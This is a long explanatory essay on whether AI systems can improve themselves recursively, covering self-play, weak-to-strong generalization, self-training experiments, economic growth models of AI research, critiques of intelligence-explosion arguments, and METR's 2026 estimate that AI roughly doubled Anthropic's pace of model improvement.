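AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, is the best-known case. It began with the rules of chess and a network that chose moves at random. In each game it played against itself, a search program used the network's guesses to look several moves ahead and found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's moves and the final result. Its guesses improved, so the next search found better moves still. After four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played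 better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

The network's teacher was always the network combined with search, which was stronger than the network alone. Training used no human games, but Zenil and colleagues point out that the loop was not closed, because the rules and the winning condition stayed fixed regardless of what the network learned.

Language models learn in a similar way through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The method works only if some attempts succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.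 If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing a correct answer.

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, limits what a program can gain from such a loop, because processing data cannot add information about the outside world that the data did not already contain. Zenil and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that information can be present and still hard to extract. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet it took centuries of play and a great deal of computing to find good ones. But if the data doesn't contain an answer even implicitly, such as whether a new drug harms the liver, someone has to make a measurement.

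### Strong students with weak teachers

A student can also outgrow its teacher by bringing knowledge of its own. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the possible gain the larger model achieved:

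(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75, and the same student would have scored 90 with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. In the most striking case, the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4. The student performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method let it keep confident answers that the teacher disagreed with. Results were much weaker on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

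Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur explained part of the effect in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). For tasks scored by squared error, and under certain assumptions about what the student can represent, they proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student improves on the teacher by failing to copy mistakes that don't fit what it has already learned, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would not improve on it.

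The extra ability in these experiments came from the large model's earlier training on human text. The weak labels mostly indicated which of its abilities the task required. This is good news for people who hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but the process cannot repeat indefinitely, because the student's own knowledge limits how much it can improve.

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied distillation, a more ordinary kind of teaching, in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of data it trains on and its teacher's error. Large students could outperform small teachers, and small students could do worse with a teacher that was too strong than with a weaker one. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training when a teacher already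 existed or would serve several students, but with enough data and computing, ordinary training caught up. On this evidence, distillation is mainly a more efficient way to reach a level that the student could have reached anyway.

### Closed loops in theory and in experiments

In a *closed loop*, the examples and the judgments all come from the same family of models. Zenil and colleagues argue that a rising score in such a loop may show only that the models' outputs have become more consistent with one another. They write in their subtitle that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", meaning building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models.

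Their argument is narrower than the subtitle suggests. They consider it too strong to claim that each generation needs some minimum share of outside data, since a shrinking share can be enough. They also allow a neural network to do the building and testing, and say that leading developers already combine language models with such methods. The proof about imitation also doesn't cover a model that judges its own answers, because keeping only the answers it rates as good changes what the student imitates. Only experiments can show whether this helps, because it depends on how good the judgments are.

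*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run mostly at Google with the company's Gemma 3 models. The model had to solve logic puzzles by working out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

In the closed loop, one model both solved the puzzles and judged the solutions. In the simplest method, the researchers asked it several times whether a solution was correct and kept only the clear verdicts. In another, the model criticized and revised its answer. Training then made the approved solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models using the true answers to judge the solutions. The table below gives test results on puzzles with two to eight people after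 a single round of training on puzzles with two or three.

| Size of model | Before training | Best closed-loop method, one round | True answers, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion weights | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

A model can improve by its own judgment if that judgment is good enough. The smallest model often changed right answers to wrong ones, while the largest closed almost the whole gap. Much larger models are in use and may do better still, though Qi and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues.

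With longer training, true answers worked better than the closed loop. Three rounds of the simplest closed-loop method on the same puzzles brought the 4-billion-weight model to 44.1 per cent, still below its score after one round with true answers. When the model moved on to puzzles with four or five people instead, it reached 44.8 per cent in the closed loop and 53.3 per cent with true answers. It also reached 53.3 per cent when it judged itself on the easy puzzles and got true answers only for the harder ones, so a modest amount of outside checking at the right moment can apparently provide most of the benefit.

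Qi and colleagues also found that after the simplest kind of closed-loop training, a model's first answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right hardly changed. The model had become better at picking among solutions it could already find. When the training questions had no automatic check, the 4-billion-weight model improved little on mathematics problems. Its score rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on one standard test and fell from 89.2 to 89.0 per cent on another.

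*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system, also called Recursa and built at Alibaba, improves a store of written instructions, skill files and memories. Agents attempt tasks, other agents running on the same model study the failures and edit the store, and the system keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. The test was legal research across the 9,288 documents of an invented law firm. An answer passed only if it met every point on the task's grading list.

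On 100 tasks not used for learning, the pass rate rose from 30 to 55 per cent with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 35 to 46 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash. The system learned, among other things, to look for agreements not to negotiate with other buyers under headings such as "Exclusivity". Earlier, it had accepted only clauses headed "No-Shop".

These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because Recursa ran five rounds of learning with each model and reported the best test score of the five. The DeepSeek scores were 48, 55, 43, 52 and 48, an average of 49, and the Qwen scores averaged 43. The improvement over no learning is still large for DeepSeek and moderate for Qwen, but nearly all of it came in the first round, and scores then rose and fell without a clear trend.

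Zhu and colleagues say Recursa learns without human experts or a stronger teacher, and it is true that neither writes the edits. But the system did not learn entirely on its own, because it had feedback on 150 training tasks and a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, graded the answers against the benchmark's lists. Recursa also does not improve the model or the software that runs it, though Zhu and colleagues describe this as ongoing work. A better set of notes makes the same model more useful in one law firm, but would help little in designing a better model.

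The experiment also bears on an objection from Salvaggio, who points out that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, whereas recursive gains need varied input. Without it, he writes, the loop behaves like a microphone too near its loudspeaker. This is a serious problem for copies that all do the same thing. Recursa's agents also shared one model, but when several learners each studied a different area of law and merged their notes, the best DeepSeek score was 55 per cent, against 43 for a single learner that studied everything. Merging may have scored higher partly because it involved more work. Still, the result suggests that copies can become usefully different through experience, even if they all keep the blind spots of their shared training.

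*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) draws a deeper reason for doubt from the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build equal or more complex ones. The paper suggests that for language models the threshold is introspection, the ability to simulate one's own workings and find what to change. Zhang and colleagues think current models fall short, and that this may be why most self-improvement loops level off quickly. But AlphaZero improved enormously without any description of its own workings, so introspection can't be necessary for getting better at a fixed task. It may matter more for a system that has to redesign itself.

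### Where an outside signal is cheap, slow or missing

How far a model can improve through such a loop therefore depends heavily on the field. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and ranked the signals they use from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's opinion of its own work). It found that researchers had demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signals were stronger. Most of the papers were only months old, so there has been little time to scrutinize most of the individual results.

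Outside signals are easiest to get in games, formal mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds and repeat the check millions of times. AI has also improved fastest in these fields. Even here, the checks are limited. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem is interesting, and a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests left out.

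In medicine, materials science and farming, good signals exist but take time. An AI system might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but finding out whether one of them helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years. Sharing helps because a result from one laboratory can reach every copy of a model at once, and many trials can run side by side. Sharing does not shorten any single trial, but simulations can if they get the relevant biology or physics right.

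Law is harder to classify. While examining Recursa's failures, Zhu and colleagues found 46 faulty points on the grading lists, across 30 of the 250 tasks. Under one of them, an internal memo counted as proof of a fact, but the signed credit agreement that recorded the same fact did not. A system trained on this list would learn to prefer the memo. Outside signals come from people and instruments, and a loop that follows those signals closely will also reproduce their mistakes.

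Some kinds of work have no agreed check. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their translations of literary texts. The revisions improved fluency and style more than faithfulness, and moved the texts closer to the revising model's usual style. Essays, political compromises and moral arguments are similarly hard to judge, because people disagree about the right answer and a model's approval of its own work doesn't show that the work is good.

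AI research, the field on which an intelligence explosion would depend, contains all of these cases. A computer can measure in seconds whether a piece of code runs faster. Finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take weeks or months. No test can show which question deserves the effort, and Chen and colleagues regard this choice as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly stopped working.

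## Whether improvement would speed up further improvement

Suppose AI systems came to do all AI research, including choosing the questions. Better systems would then do better research, which would produce still better systems. The third claim in the chain is that each turn of this loop makes the next one faster. It might instead make the next one slower, because research tends to get harder as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields as different as chip making and farming needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

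Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could speed up enough to compress years of AI progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and analyze it with a growth model that economists use for research in general.

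### A model of the loop

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let R stand for research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The model is

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same team achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as A rises.

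While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting a multiple of A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c′·A^(λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises along with A, and progress accelerates. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two made-up cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

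| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |

When r is 0.67, progress slows but never stops. A value below 1 therefore rules out a runaway, but enormous change is still possible over a couple of decades, since ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

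### Why nothing reaches infinity

When r is 1.5, the doubling times in this example add up to 7.7 years, so the equation implies that A passes every finite value within that time, as speed does in Solomonoff's example of machines that design faster processors. But the fiftieth doubling would have to take about ten hours, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that chip speed is limited. They conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

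The philosopher Toby Ord generalizes the point about time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time* and shows that growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. He thinks the economists' models make such growth look easier to achieve than it is.

Growth can still be explosive with a fixed generation time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After two years, A is about 69 billion times its starting value. It is still finite, but it has grown far faster than exponentially. Showing that A can't become infinite therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

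### Estimates of r

If progress and research effort have both grown steadily for a while, r is roughly the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, both studies draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The two studies' agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if they had used separate data.

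Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort in three areas of AI research by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training software. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The same equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so it can't hold for long after the ninth doubling and may fail well before it.

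Two fields with the same r can accelerate at very different rates, because the length of each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up in this scenario would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

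The figure may be high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it can operate a trained model.

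Correcting other omissions would raise estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant physicist may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

The value of r matters only once AI does essentially all the research. At present, people and AI systems work together, so a different calculation is needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating today if the number of people and chips stopped growing. The paper calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is close to what most writers mean by an intelligence explosion.

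A better model raises research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better model. Each step in this loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the size of the improvement produced by one pass through the loop, relative to the small improvement that started it. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration.

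Two of the three numbers have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research effort is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index.

They have almost no direct evidence on how much a better model raises research effort, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be. If one extra point on the index raises effort by a fraction x, algorithms become more efficient by about the same fraction, and the index rises by about 6.5x points. The loop sustains itself if that rise is more than one point, which requires x to exceed about 0.15. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching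 from 4.7 to 4.8 raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI had no effect on engineers' productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as some of the company's engineers estimated in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Meeting the threshold would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

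The result depends heavily on the estimates used. They list but do not use an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. But if AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, below even that lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

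Even a loop that crossed the threshold could drop back below it. Suppose training a model takes two consecutive steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Shortening that step to one hour reduces the total from 100 hours to 51, but speeding it up further can never make training more than twice as fast as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. The spurt ends unless AI learns to do the remaining part too. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work in which automation advances fast enough to overcome this obstacle, but neither group has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

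A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some direct evidence of diminishing returns. Contributors made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that people spent about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, on each 1 per cent of speed-up. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

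The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues say their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. If extra robots can't reach any higher, buying more of them soon stops helping. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and better models may well find improvements that these agents can't. Still, the comparison explains how AI can make real discoveries in a field without starting runaway improvement there.

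### The need for experiments

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training models on chips. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the capabilities index, estimated that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never became part of a product.

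Much depends on whether more thinking can replace some of those experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, and a company multiplies its thinking by 100 without adding computing power. The table shows what happens under three assumptions, with thinking and computing power both starting at 1.

| How well thinking replaces experiments | Formula for research effort | Effort after the change |
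|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | (thinking + computing)/2 | 50.5 |
| Partly | √(thinking × computing) | 10 |
| Poorly | 2/(1/thinking + 1/computing) | 1.98 |

If thinking replaces experiments poorly, even an infinite amount of it less than doubles the effort, because the company has to wait for its chips. In the growth model, R soon stops rising with A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A would eventually take 1.32 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times. If thinking can partly replace experiments, R grows only as fast as the square root of A, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long. So even partial dependence on experiments can turn acceleration into slowdown, unless r is above 2.

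Eth and Davidson have a good reply, which they summarize in a LessWrong post also titled *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, the same chips can run more and more experiments, so effective computing power grows with A.

But this works only if experiments can stay small while the largest models grow. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest size, the experiments grow as fast as the models, and better algorithms don't let the company run more of them. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible in that case. They also note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve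 those predictions.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor replaces computing power at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

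Another finding strengthens the objection. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when the amount of computing keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible explanation that would weaken the objection. Companies kept building larger models, so researchers may have looked for ideas that suited them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different ideas.

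### Chips and factories

If computing power is the bottleneck, AI could help to make more of it. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or helps to produce more chips. The software loop is the fastest, since a new program can spread to every machine in a company within hours. A new chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build.

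This makes a sudden explosion less likely but allows for a slower one. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. But the economic loop depends on customers, power stations and political consent, any of which could fall short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

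Diminishing returns to research are not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast returns diminish. Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, which sceptics often cite as a sign that an explosion would stall. Over the same period, density grew by a factor of roughly two million, so ideas got harder to find much more slowly than chips improved. Dividing the growth rate of density by that of research effort gives an r of about 5. In farming, where research effort has grown much faster than yields, r is well below 1.

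### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence can be measured as a single quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is a collection of different abilities. A squirrel can remember where thousands of nuts are buried, which most people could not do, but few people would call it smarter than a human. Kelly argued that if minds differ in kind, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be "smarter than humans" or to keep getting smarter.

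The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. In his view, most of what makes people capable lies in books, tools and institutions. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments, yet it progresses at a roughly steady pace even though the resources it uses grow exponentially.

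Kelly's objection, like Riemer and Peter's, doesn't rule out the loop, which only requires AI to get better at AI research. But the lack of a single scale creates a serious measurement problem. Chan and colleagues admit they don't know how A should balance doing the same work more cheaply against doing work that was impossible before.

It also leaves open how far an explosion would reach. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI might then improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where results are quick to check, and much more slowly at running a hospital. Such a system might still discover a way of learning that works in every field.

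Chollet's comparison with science is harder to dismiss, because it restates the argument for a large β. The growth model does suggest one important difference, which is that a discovery in AI could increase the number of AI researchers the same day. A discovery in physics doesn't produce new physicists, and universities need decades to train many more. On Chollet's side, *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social. On that view, the next one would come from many agents and people working together rather than one mind that improves itself.

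### Thorstad against Chalmers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad mainly objects that believers have not done enough to defend the claim about growth. Chalmers' argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, so the gains never shrink.

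In defense of this, Chalmers points out that small differences in ability can have very large effects. Alan Turing's brain was probably not very different from an average person's, but he helped invent the computer. Chalmers therefore thinks a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to a further increase of more than 10 per cent.

The example shows that a small difference sometimes matters a great deal, but not that each further small difference would matter as much through dozens of generations. Turing also worked on a problem that was ready for someone to solve, and his successors have needed large teams and expensive factories to improve the computer further. Thorstad is right that a claim about sustained growth needs evidence about growth. In the model's terms, Chalmers assumes that r stays at 1 or above over a very long range, but he gives little reason to expect this.

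Thorstad's evidence has limits too. The diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical constraints he relies on are all real, but physical limits could be far above present systems, and r has been high in some fields and low in others. Since he wrote, economists have begun to measure the quantities in dispute. Their estimates are too uncertain to settle whether an explosion would happen, but they establish it as a serious possibility, which the philosophical arguments alone did not.

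### What faster knowledge transfer changes

Copying affects the growth model mainly through R, because a company that has trained one good AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, without years of teaching each one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a reasonable range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the 10 trillion or so tokens of text that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems use on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power than present systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, says only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today.

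An increase of this size could matter a great deal even if r were below 1. Suppose λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, and copying suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand. Progress becomes about 16 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 23 days instead of a year. Progress then slows rather than running away, but by the time it returns to its original pace, about six years later, A has grown a millionfold. This assumes that the extra researchers don't have to wait for experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the same increase in researchers would less than double research effort.

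Sharing results can also raise λ by keeping researchers from duplicating work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how writing, printing and digital networks did this for people, and notes that progress can accelerate when such gains outweigh the rising effort that new discoveries require. When λ and β are close, better sharing could therefore turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. For example, if it raised λ from 0.4 to 0.7 while β stayed at 0.6, each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last.

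It could also fail to raise λ at all. Salvaggio's objection about the lack of varied input suggests that a million copies of one model may all produce the same ideas, in which case most of them would add little. Some work has to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested their growth models mostly on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large research workforces.

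Faster transfer does not by itself change β. If one copy's experiment fails, the others can know within seconds and try something else, but finding an idea that works is as hard as before.

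## How much AI now speeds up the making of AI

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR reached this conclusion after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, and published it on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, though the public can check very little of it.

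### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project began on 12 August, ended on 29 October and needed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

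The data covered models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw their test scores but neither requested nor received access to the models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also use. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress would have become 1.9 times as fast.

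| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers together | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks, in METR's judgment | About 2 times |

METR added that it "would not be surprised" if the last figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgment, though some accounts call it a confidence interval, including thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length. METR formed the judgment from all the evidence it saw, including non-public interviews and records. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

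Brinsa explains that the confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows the results when METR changes its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. An index needs such an assumption to compare gains on different tests, such as a rise from 90 to 95 per cent on one and a rise from 40 to 50 on another. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the test scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10 per cent.

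The figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's, which is a further reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It's also possible that Anthropic really has pulled ahead in using AI for research.

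Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The evidence from the newer models makes a lasting change in pace more likely.

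Even a reliable doubling on the index might not mean a doubling on every kind of task. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI was already improving fastest on these tasks, where outside feedback is easy to get. METR also said it might have underestimated the acceleration, partly because AI may soon take over more of the research.

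### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the usual explanation for better models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, that share equals 0.8 times the old pace, so without the added help from AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

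METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so people never ran some experiments. With AI, the researcher said, people now test far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

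METR gave these polls very little weight, for good reason. Employees answered by clicking an emoji, and they estimated their own speed, not the company's. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day still has to wait for the chips to run them, and all ten may fail. The growth models in the previous section predict this bottleneck, which may explain much of the difference between 12 times and 2 times.

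Estimates also depend on how productivity is measured. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict measure for an earlier claim that staff had become four times as productive. By this measure, the claim means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. In a survey of 349 technical workers elsewhere, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median estimate was lower, with AI multiplying the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR has doubts even about that.

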